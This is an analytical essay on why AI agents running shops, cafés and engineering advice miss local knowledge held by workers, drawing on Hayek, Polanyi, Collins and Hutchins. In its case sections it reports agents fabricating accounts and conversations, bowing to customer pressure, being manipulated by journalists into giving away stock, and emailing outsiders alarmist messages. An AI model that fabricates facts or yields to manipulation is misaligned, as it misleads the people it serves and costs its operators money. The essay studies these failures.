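# Why general-purpose AI agents fail at local context that frontline workers know

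## What local context is and what an AI agent is given

Local context is the facts, constraints and customs that determine whether an action works at a particular site. People learn it by working there, and much of it is never written down. Companies now give AI agents work in shops, warehouses, dispatch rooms and business software, where success often depends on local context.

In a hypothetical warehouse with two loading bays, the gate of bay 2 sticks after a night of heavy rain because water collects in its floor track, and two people need twenty minutes to free it. Everyone on the early shift knows this. A packer who joined last year learned it on her first wet morning, when a colleague sent a lorry to bay 1 and told her why. The company then has an AI agent assign lorries. The agent reads the bookings, bay sizes and floor plan, and after another night of heavy rain it sends a refrigerated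 lorry to bay 2, which is nearer the cold store. The assignment breaks no rule in any file the agent can open. The packer could have prevented the delay with one sentence, but she hears of the plan only when the lorry is already at the gate.

The system in this story is a general-purpose agent, an AI system built on a broadly trained language model that uses tools to act over many steps and is not designed for any one site. The packer is a frontline worker, a person who does the work where it happens, as drivers, dispatchers, baristas, nurses and on-call engineers also do. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in industry, distinguishes general-purpose agents from industry agents, which work in a specific business setting with domain knowledge and specialised tools. An industry agent equipped for logistics would have more information about dock scheduling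 in general, but no more about bay 2.

### What the agent has to go on

Whatever the agent can use about the warehouse comes from one of five places:

- Trained weights, the numbers inside the model that its developer sets by training it on a very large body of text. They hold a good deal about gates, rain and rust, and nothing about this gate unless somebody published it.
- Instructions, which the company writes before the agent starts, for example to use the free bay nearest to where the goods will go.
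- Retrieved documents: manuals, policies and notes that a search program finds and passes to the model during the task.
- Tool outputs, meaning whatever comes back when the agent queries the booking system, a weather service or a sensor on a door.
- What people tell it, such as a message from the shift lead or a driver's complaint.

Everything on this list except the weights reaches the model through its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. Tang and colleagues describe the window as a temporary working memory, whose contents disappear after the task unless another component stores them. If the packer tells the agent that bay 2 has stuck again, she may have to repeat it on the next wet morning. The survey also notes that an agent does not learn what it looks up, and that the document store and the search limit how well it can do. Developers can train a model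 further on specialised material, and the survey lists models adapted this way for medicine, radiology and investment. Those fields produce far more text to train on than a loading bay, which produces hardly any.

The agent lacks a fact rather than the ability to reason. At the end of 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent could write and test a new bay-assignment program before the shift ended, and the program would still send the lorry to bay 2. In a programming task, much of what decides success is in files the agent can open, and it can run the program to see whether it works. The early shift knows the state of the gate, but the agent's inputs don't include it. A more capable model would be more likely to suspect that a gate might stick, and perhaps to ask about it, but it could not work out which gate from those inputs. The same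 puzzle arises with the café in Stockholm that an AI agent ran.

### Knowledge that stays with the people on site

The economist Hayek (1945) described this problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argues against central economic planning. He distinguished scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples resemble situations in a warehouse. They include a machine that stands partly idle, a surplus stock that can bridge an interruption in supplies, and a shipper who earns a living from the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. He argued that practically everyone has some advantage over everyone else in this kind of knowledge, but that others benefit from it only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in it.

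Hayek also explained why a central office could not collect all these facts. It would work from statistics, which group together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, even though one of those particulars may decide the case. "Two loading bays" is a statistic of this sort. This argument is somewhat weaker now, because a language model can read a sentence about the gate without reducing it to a statistic. His point about change has held up better. Hayek argued that goods keep moving because people make new arrangements every day in response to things they did not know the day before. A note about a gate can become outdated because it describes the gate as it was when someone wrote it.

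Hayek argued that the "man on the spot" cannot decide solely from knowledge of the immediate surroundings, because he also needs to learn how a decision fits into everything else. In a market economy, prices convey that information in condensed form, but a warehouse has no prices to coordinate the use of its bays. The packer may not know that a delivery of medicines needs bay 1 at six o'clock, and the agent, which has read the bookings, may be the only party on site with that information. Both the packer's and the agent's knowledge is incomplete, so the packer's objection to a plan is not automatically the better judgement.

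Hayek's shipper could tell anyone which hold was empty, but some knowledge is hard to put into words. Its usual name, tacit knowledge, comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 2009; first published in 1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) uses another of his favourite examples, cycling. To stay upright at speed v with an angle of imbalance α, a cyclist must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. Cyclists do this without having heard of the rule, and memorising it does not keep anyone upright.

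In Polanyi's explanation, a skilled person attends to the result and relies on many clues without attending to them, as a blind man feels the pavement at the tip of his stick and hardly notices the pressure on his palm. Shifting attention to the clues makes the performance worse. Such skills can be taught, but *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) argues that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. A medical student, for example, can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

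He also argued that even explicit knowledge depends on someone's tacit grasp of how to apply it. For example, the shift lead might add a line to the agent's instructions saying that the gate of bay 2 sticks after heavy rain. Someone still has to judge what counts as heavy and whether six dry hours since midnight are enough for the gate to move freely, and the agent lacks the early shift's experience of forty wet mornings.

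The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's single label covered things that have little in common. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from stating it:

- Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated because of how people happen to stand to one another. Somebody keeps a secret, or nobody thinks to ask, or a full list would cost too much to make.
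- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body and brain, like balance on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. Riding the same bicycle through traffic takes this as well.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can foresee. He also warns that these three kinds mostly occur together and feel alike to the learner.

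In this classification, knowledge of the sticking gate is relational, so its absence has no deep cause. It fits what Collins calls mismatched saliences, where a person who wants to explain everything leaves out something essential because they assume the listener already knows it. To avoid this, the speaker needs a fair idea of what the listener knows. That is hard for workers to judge when an agent can discuss gate motors at length but has no information about bay 2. Between people, the mismatch clears up when the two sides watch each other work, as Collins (2001) observed of laboratory scientists. An agent that has access to the site only through text does not get that opportunity.

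The case that started Collins on this work shows how much a plain word can leave unexplained. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new design of gas laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on his work, quotes his finding that no scientist succeeded with written sources alone. One builder, Bob Harrison, knew that certain leads had to be "short", but when he made them what he considered short, the laser would not fire. He eventually had to hang heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame to bring them close enough. The field later came to understand the leads as a matter of inductance and settled on a limit of eight inches. Before that, scientists who copied a working laser got the leads right without knowing that they mattered.

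The essay objects that it is odd to call this tacit knowledge if nobody knew anything about the leads. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* similarly complains that Collins treats a skill as less tacit once a machine can do the same task, although the human's way of knowing has not changed. The complaint seems fair as philosophy, but Collins's way of classifying skills is more useful to someone fitting an agent to a site. He describes an old warehouseman who can walk to any part you ask for but could never list where everything is. Interviewing him would not produce the list, but the firm could replace his skill with numbered racks and a good catalogue.

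Tacit knowledge is not necessarily beyond a language model's reach. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that these models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, concedes that neural networks have become startlingly better at handling language and could keep up with human knowledge as it changes. But a model can learn the unstated habits of a language from an enormous amount of writing, while the customs of a twelve-person shift leave almost no written record. For a single site, this shortage of material probably matters more than whether the knowledge is tacit.

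### Four reasons a local fact can be missing

For practical purposes the theories reduce to four reasons why an agent lacks a fact about its site. They call for different repairs.

| Why the agent lacks the fact | Example at the loading bay | What can be done |
|---|---|---|
| It was never recorded | The whole early shift knows that the gate sticks, and no document mentions it | Ask the workers or watch them, and write it down |
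| It is recorded where the agent cannot look | A mechanic logged the fault in a maintenance system for which the agent has no login | Give the agent access, or copy the entry to a place it searches |
| The record is out of date | The site guide warns against bay 2, but a fitter replaced the track in May | Make someone responsible for the entry and check it against the gate |
| It cannot be put fully into words | A packer can tell from the drag of the gate whether one more pull will free it or break the motor | Leave that judgement to the packer, or change the equipment so that nobody needs it |

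An investigator can classify a failure by asking a few questions at the site. Did anyone on shift know the fact? Did any file contain it, and could the agent open that file? Was the entry true on the day? Could a newcomer have acted correctly on the worker's own explanation? The answers often point to more than one reason, and fixing the wrong one achieves little. For example, giving the agent access to more files doesn't help if no file contains the fact. The laser leads are a harder case of an unrecorded fact, because the people who got them right could not have reported it. An investigator would have had to compare working lasers with ones that didn't work.

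Office work offers a fuller example of records that are scattered and go out of date. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software firm SAP Signavio, describes an agent that must decide what to do with an invoice that does not match its purchase order. A standard procedure accepts price differences below 250 euros from preferred suppliers. A procurement policy sends every discrepancy on medical equipment to compliance review, whatever the amount. A help article explains that the product category normally determines which specialist handles the case, but at one subsidiary the plant does. An agent that found only the standard procedure would wrongly accept a 200-euro discrepancy on a medical device. And if the company lowers the limit to 100 euros, any agent with the old figure in its own instructions will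 keep applying it.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues conclude that organisations already have vast amounts of knowledge, and that the core difficulty is turning it into a form agents can use. This is true of their invoice example, but they constructed it to make the point, so it cannot show how often real failures are like it. At the loading bay, the knowledge is in people's heads, and converting documents will not produce it. Researchers on distributed cognition would expect this, because they treat the thinking in a workplace as shared across people, tools and routines.

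Workers' memories go out of date, as files do. If the fitter replaced the gate's track in May and told only the day shift, the early shift may steer lorries away from the gate until Christmas even though it works, and an agent that sent a lorry there would be right.

Collins argues that any single piece of relational knowledge can be made explicit, but not all of it at once, because people will always keep secrets, misjudge what others know, and have habits whose importance nobody has noticed. The shift lead can add the gate to the agent's instructions, but not the forklift battery that has started dying at ten in the morning, because so far only the forklift's driver has noticed it.

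## What went wrong when AI agents ran real shops and systems

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, has let them run businesses with real money: a café in Stockholm, a shop in San Francisco and, with the AI company Anthropic, a small snack shop in Anthropic's offices. Another case, an outage of Amazon's website, involved an agent that only gave advice. People at the three businesses noticed many of the agents' mistakes straight away, but workers can sometimes spot a mistake that the agent could have avoided without their local knowledge.

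### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs rented a space in the Vasastan district and put an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model, in charge of a café there. The café opened on 18 April 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it had a budget of $21,000 and that Mona had a few simple instructions: run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details alone. Mona hired baristas, arranged electricity and internet, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It worked through email, websites and the messaging service Slack, which it used to send the staff their orders.

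In the first week of stocking up, the agent ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, the agent suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

The agent made two different errors here. The first was missing a local fact, that the kitchen had no stove. The baristas knew this from working there, and asking them one question would have prevented the order. The second error was proposing to use the oven. High-speed ovens usually cook with microwaves as well as hot air, and many kitchen guides warn that eggs burst in a microwave. The agent had some information about the oven, since it proposed using it, and the model's training data almost certainly included the warning, but the agent did not connect the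 two.

The mistake with the tinned tomatoes was more like the one with the oven than the one with the stove. The agent evidently had the local information it needed, that this café's fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, because it tried to solve the problem. But it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and people don't need to have worked in Vasastan to know that these make a poor sandwich.

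One of the baristas, Kajetan Grzelczak, put the surplus on a "wall of shame" behind the counter, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and ten litres of cooking oil. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that he told the news agency AFP he could not use these goods for anything the agent had put on the menu. The agent also ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order deadline on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

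Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suspected that the context window was the cause. She explained that once earlier orders had dropped out of it, the agent had no record of them. That would explain why the agent ordered the same supplies again, but not why it bought tomatoes in a form that no dish on the menu called for.

The agent also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed a sketch of the site, which it had drawn without ever having seen the street outside. The police sent it back for revision, and the agent later got the permit. The agent also sent suppliers repeated emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its mistaken orders. Willison objects that such experiments take time from outsiders who never agreed to take part, and he wants a human to check any action that affects them.

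By early May the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, though some of the spending was on setup. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café was not yet making a profit and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A café with ten customers a day would probably lose money even if its manager never misordered anything, so the losses are weak evidence about local knowledge compared with the individual errors.

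### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in April 2026 under an agent that Andon Labs calls Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the set-up. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000, a company card, internet access, email, a phone line and a view of the shop through security cameras. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told the agent to open a store and make a profit. The agent chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs (Fortune, 2026).

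Nobody came to work on the shop's opening weekend. *An AI built a boutique with $100,000, then panicked* attributes this to a scheduling failure. The agent was responsible for the schedule, and this was a planning error because it could have checked that the shop had staff for opening day without any special knowledge of the neighbourhood.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* adds that the agent placed large, unnecessary orders. According to Moneywise, Andon Labs' staff approve significant purchases, so either these orders were too small for review or a person approved them. The agent also predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months. The founders thought this was unlikely, and the shop had still not made a profit as of August.

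The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier, but did not apply it when one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Instead, it gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. It recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The agent had information about the lateness and had the policy in storage, but it did not look up the policy until someone prompted it.

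### The snack shop in Anthropic's office

The oldest of the three businesses is Project Vend. In its first phase, in spring 2025, Anthropic had a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius run a shop consisting of a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices, talk to customers on Slack and email Andon Labs, but none of its tools let it see the room. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and secretly posed as the wholesaler.

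The agent sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept selling it after a customer pointed this out. It also offered staff a 25 per cent discount. When an employee reminded it that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", the agent agreed that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

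Both cases suggest that telling an agent what it doesn't know is not always enough. In the earlier loading bay example, one sentence from the packer would have solved the problem. Here, customers told the agent what it was missing, but this had no lasting effect. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. The company also called learning and memory substantial challenges.

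The biggest losses came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others made similar requests, and the agent quoted prices without doing any research. It bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) presents both the company's explanation and the press reports Amazon disputes. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. It attributed that one incident to an engineer following "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

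If the statement is accurate, this is the clearest example of an outdated record. The word "inferred" suggests that the wiki may not have contained the bad advice itself. It may have described an earlier state of the system, from which the agent worked out what the engineer should do. The agent's advice could affect the website only through a person, but that check failed, perhaps because the engineer's knowledge of the system was no more recent than the wiki page. The quoted statement does not identify the agent, its model or anyone who knew that the page was old.

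The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. In a note reported by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the systems behind Amazon's online shops, wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon called the meeting routine and denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

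Both accounts could be true, since an old wiki page could have caused one incident while AI-assisted changes contributed to a longer run of trouble. But Amazon had a reason to prefer the narrower wiki explanation, which blames a page and an engineer. That explanation therefore shows that this kind of error happens, but not how much of the trouble it caused.

### Which errors came from a missing local fact

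One way to sort the errors is to ask whether the agent would probably have acted correctly if someone had given it the relevant fact in time. If so, the missing fact was the problem. The table groups the errors that plausibly pass this test, and a few borderline ones, under the four reasons an agent can lack a fact about its site.

| Why the agent lacked the fact | Error | Who had the fact | How the error surfaced |
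|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had recorded it | Eggs for a café with no stove | The baristas | They told the agent that they could not cook eggs |
| Nobody had recorded it | Coke Zero on sale beside a free supply | Anthropic's office staff | A customer pointed it out, and the agent carried on |
| A record existed, but the agent could not or did not look there | Permit sketch of an unseen street | Anyone at the café's door | The police returned the sketch |
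| A record existed, but the agent could not or did not look there | Surplus gloves and napkins | The baristas, who could see the stock | Supplies piled up |
| A record existed, but the agent could not or did not look there | Attendance policy not applied | Andon Labs | Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory |
| A record existed, but the agent could not or did not look there | Metal cubes priced below cost | Andon Labs, as the wholesaler | The shop lost money |
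| The record was out of date | Bad advice to an Amazon engineer | Amazon has named nobody | An incident on the website |
| Nobody can put it fully into words | No clear case; the daily bread order comes closest | Perhaps the baristas | Sandwiches came off the menu |

Some of these classifications are guesses. If Andon Labs had an inventory of the kitchen on file, the egg error belongs with the failures to consult records. The street in Vasastan appears on public maps, though a map may not show how much pavement is free for tables. Four of the eight errors concern existing records, including a rule the agent had written and orders it had placed, so an agent can lose track of its own records well before tacit knowledge becomes a problem.

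The last row is nearly empty, perhaps because of how these stories reach the public. A journalist can report that a café has no stove, but a barista who senses that the café will sell eight sandwiches that day, and cannot say why, has no anecdote to offer. The agent's lack of that sense may still cost more over a year than the eggs did. The published cases therefore probably undercount errors caused by missing this kind of knowledge.

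Other errors would have happened even with perfect local information:

- **Fabrication.** Claudius told customers for a time to pay into an account that did not exist. It also invented a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, claimed to have signed a contract at the home address of the Simpsons, and promised to deliver goods in person in a blue blazer. The permit sketch belongs here too, since the agent drew a street that it had never seen.
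- **Giving in to customers.** People talked the agent into discount codes, lower prices after the sale and free goods, among them a tungsten cube.
- **Missed openings.** Someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.
- **Arithmetic.** In a message that Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reproduces, a supervising agent compared a revenue target of $15,000 with current revenue of $2,649.20 and put the gap at $12,287.25. The correct figure is $12,350.80.

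These errors need different fixes. A list of the kitchen's equipment would have prevented the mistake with the eggs but not the invented payment account. Counting every failure as evidence for the importance of local knowledge overstates that importance, and a company that gives its agent a detailed site guide may find that the agent still hands out discounts.

### What changed in the second phase of Project Vend

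The second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, is the closest thing to an experiment on these repairs. Money-losing weeks had largely disappeared, and the business had added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic and Andon Labs had replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which they had trained to run a shop. They had also rewritten the agent's instructions and changed what it could see.

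The inventory system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, and a customer management system tracked customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. The agent could check prices and delivery times with a web browser and use payment links to collect money before it ordered anything. Anthropic also added a procedure to the agent's prompts. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before it replied. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counted this among its most effective changes and compared procedures to an institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes.

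The cubes are the best evidence for the view that such failures come from missing access and poor set-up. An agent that cannot see what it paid for an item may easily sell it at a loss, and showing it the purchase price removes that cause. After the first phase, Anthropic predicted that better prompts and tools would fix many of the errors, and sales in good faith did improve a great deal.

The effect of access is hard to separate from other changes. The models improved over the same period, the phases were not clearly separated, and Andon Labs bought a laser engraver that made some tungsten cubes profitable. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. Separating these causes would require running the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools. Anthropic reports no such comparison.

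One of the additions, a manager agent called Seymour Cash that Anthropic gave Claudius, did not help much. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspected that the shop began to make money in spite of Cash. A supervisor like this can add little when its subordinate lacks a fact, because it runs on the same underlying model and knows no more about the office.

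Even with better tools, the agents were still gullible and overlooked the law. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee mentioned a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Both laws are public, unlike local context such as the sticking gate, and were probably in the models' training data, but nothing prompted the agents to check.

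Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim from an employee during the vote on a name for the new manager. The employee said that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. After some further confusion, the agent announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Claudius depended on staff to report local facts such as how people had voted. Letting staff tell an agent what they know is the obvious remedy for unrecorded facts, but staff can also joke or lie, and an agent that cannot see the office has few ways to tell when they are doing so.

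Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The journalists manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The calmer results at Anthropic's office may therefore be partly because customers there had stopped trying to manipulate the agent.

### Newer models and the limits of the evidence

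More capable models might make fewer of these errors, and Andon Labs has begun testing some of them on real businesses. In a trial that started on 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five online businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 per business, but made no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* results include a business that printed funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503.

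This trial has little bearing on local context because the businesses had no kitchen, no loading bay and no staff who knew things the agent didn't. Also, 77 hours is a short time to find customers. A better test would be to put one of these models in charge of the Stockholm café and count how often the baristas had to correct it.

There are only four cases, and Andon Labs was involved in three of them. None has a comparison group. Nobody gave a human manager the same $21,000 and the same empty space, and people opening their first café also order too many supplies, such as napkins. Nobody ran the same agent with and without a list of the kitchen's equipment. The customers were also unusual. Anthropic's staff set out to trick Claudius, and visitors to Andon Market often try to haggle with Luna, according to a shop worker interviewed for Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

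The experimenters also gain from attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for the startup, and Lukas Petersson has said that he wants to show people something in the real world that is "way more than a chatbot". In September 2026 the company announced that it was opening up its platform, so it now also has a product to promote. Anthropic sells the model that ran the snack shop. These interests could lead the accounts to favour successes or comic failures, and either would distort how often each kind of error appears. Andon Labs published the story of the exploding eggs itself, which counts in its favour, although the story is also good publicity.

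## How a work site keeps knowledge in people, tools and routines

Any of the baristas in Stockholm could have told the agent that the kitchen had no stove. Other knowledge a site depends on is spread across several people, their tools and their habits, so no one person has all of it. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the study of such arrangements, called distributed cognition, on the bridges of US Navy ships. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats a ship's navigation team as a system that computes.

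### How a navigation team fixes a ship's position

In open water one person usually does the navigating. When a ship enters or leaves port, the work can become too much for one person, and a team takes over. Hutchins watched such a team bring a helicopter carrier, which he calls the Palau, through San Diego harbour. Charles Bazerman's contribution to Keller and Bazerman (1996), *Review Symposium*, sets out the routine, which up to ten people usually repeat every three minutes:

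1. At a signal over the intercom, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, aim telescopic sights at three landmarks that the team has already chosen. Each sight has a compass scale, from which they read the landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north.
2. They report the figures over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes the figures in a log and repeats them aloud.
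4. The plotter sets each bearing on a protractor-like tool called a hoey and draws a line on the chart through the landmark.
5. The ship is where the three lines cross. Meanwhile another sailor measures and records the depth of the water, and from time to time the team compares the result with radar and other instruments.

Each bearing puts the ship somewhere on one line. If a landmark lies at X east and Y north on the chart and its bearing is θ, the ship's position (x, y) satisfies (X − x) cos θ = (Y − y) sin θ. Two landmarks give two equations, enough to find x and y. The plotter gets the same answer by drawing the lines. Hutchins argues that the tools turn the task into a different one rather than amplify anyone's mental abilities. In this case, the plotter lines up an arm and draws along it instead of doing trigonometry.

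The third line is a check. Three perfect bearings would meet at a point, but real ones form a small triangle. An error of one degree on a landmark three nautical miles away moves its line by about 100 metres, which makes the triangle larger. The plotter can then see that something is wrong, but not which bearing is off.

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) recorded teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, although the teams caught and corrected nearly all of the errors. Someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected how many there were. To catch an error, they argue, a person needs access to the faulty work or some sign of it, enough knowledge to expect something different, and attention to spare. The person's perspective on the task also affects which errors stand out.

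Navy careers happen to supply the first two together. A sailor starts with the simplest job, taking bearings, and then moves on to recording and plotting, the same order in which the figures are passed along. The people who receive a bad figure have therefore usually done the job that produced it. At noon one day, someone asked a novice how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour by four. The ship was already west of the harbour, but the novice marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor saw at once that this left no time for the return. If the ship was already an hour out, for example, it could go west for only another hour and a half. He could see the mistake because the novice was working on the chart in front of him.

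Team members with overlapping knowledge don't always catch each other's errors or help each other learn from them. Seifert and Hutchins describe bearing takers who act as "meter readers", reporting three digits without thinking of them as a direction, and so miss errors they could have recognised. A heavy workload can both cause more errors and leave people less attention for catching them. A busy colleague's correction is sometimes only a complaint, which teaches the novice little.

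Hutchins's account has some support outside his own research. In an online discussion of his earlier article *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a reader who had seen the work on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 said the description matched what they saw. The reader added that a second team plots the ship's position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup.

### Memory in a cockpit's instruments

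Much of the knowledge in the ship's team passes between people. Hutchins looks more closely at the knowledge held in equipment in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). As an airliner slows to land, its pilots extend flaps and slats, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. For a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 weighing 122,000 pounds, the minimum is 227 knots with everything retracted and 177 knots with only the slats out, and the landing speed with full flaps is 128 knots.

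About half an hour before landing, while the crew still has time, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet to the card that lists speeds for that weight. This pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the rim of an airspeed dial. Later, when the needle nears a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next flap setting, and neither pilot has to recall a speed such as 177.

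Speed bugs let pilots judge whether a needle is close to a marker instead of recalling a number and comparing it with another. Hutchins rejects the usual description of the bugs as helping pilots remember, because the pilots' own memories are no better than before. He writes that "the memory of the cockpit is not made primarily of pilot memory". The booklet stores information that holds for the aircraft's whole working life, and the bugs store information that holds for the current landing.

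On the final approach, a pilot must call out any deviation of more than five knots from the target speed. An orange marker on the dial shows the target, and its base is about ten knots wide, so pilots can simply check whether the needle points at any part of it. An engineer who wrote the specifications for another airliner's dial told Hutchins that they did not state the width of the base. The engineers had drawn it that wide so that the marker would be easy to find without hiding too much of the scale. The marker's use as a measuring tool is very like the local facts that agents miss. No document lists it, and a designer who made the base narrower would take it away.

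The claim about the unit of analysis, the thing a researcher sets out to explain, has two parts. First, researchers can use the same method to study a whole cockpit that cognitive scientists use to study a person, asking how it represents information and how those representations change and move. Much of this is easier to observe in a cockpit than in a person, since cards and dials are in plain view. Second, such a system may have cognitive properties that do not reduce to those of its members. For example, a team can reliably produce correct positions although its members often make mistakes. Neither part requires a ship to have a mind, and Hutchins says that knowledge of the people still matters.

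The claim leaves open where the system ends. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who also contributed to the review symposium, objected that Hutchins sometimes treats the landscape as a given. The engineers and cartographers who made the charts had some of the landmarks placed on Point Loma, at the harbour mouth. Similarly, the firm that services a warehouse's gates may be part of the system, even though none of its staff are on the shift.

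### Stories about copiers and overheard calls

Ships and airliners might be special cases, because they have written procedures for nearly everything. Photocopier repair in the 1980s depended more on conversation. By 1984 the anthropologist Julian Orr was studying Xerox's repair technicians, according to Books in Progress. He found that they solved the most baffling faults by discussing them.

*Talking about Machines* (Orr, 1996) describes diagnosis as a narrative process in which technicians put together a coherent account of what is wrong with the machine. When they knew many facts about a copier but could not yet see which ones explained the fault, they told "war stories" about earlier repairs. Colleagues who had missed those repairs learned from the stories, so the stories also stored what the group knew. A review of the book, *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (Geiger, 2008), stresses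 that the technicians looked after a three-way relationship between themselves, the customers and the machines. A record of which part a technician replaced would contain little about how the technicians reached a diagnosis or looked after that relationship.

Staff in London Underground control rooms could pass on information without addressing anyone. In *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, Heath and Luff (1991) studied the informal practices staff used to coordinate their tasks. A line controller, who managed the gaps between trains, sat beside an information assistant, who kept passengers and stations informed. Each could overhear the other's calls and see where on the wall diagram of the line the other was looking or pointing, according to a University of St Andrews summary of the study. So when a controller told a driver to wait, the assistant heard it too and could warn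 passengers without being told separately.

The room also had a paper timetable, which staff marked temporarily when service broke down so that everyone worked from the same changes. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, the division of labour was flexible, and people helped with one another's work although their formal roles were quite different. Giving each role its own screen and headset could satisfy both job descriptions but stop staff from overhearing one another. In *Collaboration and control*, Heath and Luff (1992) mention the suggestion that some workplace technology fails because it takes too little account of ordinary practice.

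### What a plan leaves open

The timetable is still useful, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman explained why in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She argued that a plan is a resource for action but does not determine it. A canoeist above a set of rapids may plan to keep left and then cut between two rocks, but once in the rapids responds to the current with skills that the plan doesn't describe. The plan still helps if it gets the canoe into a good position for using those skills.

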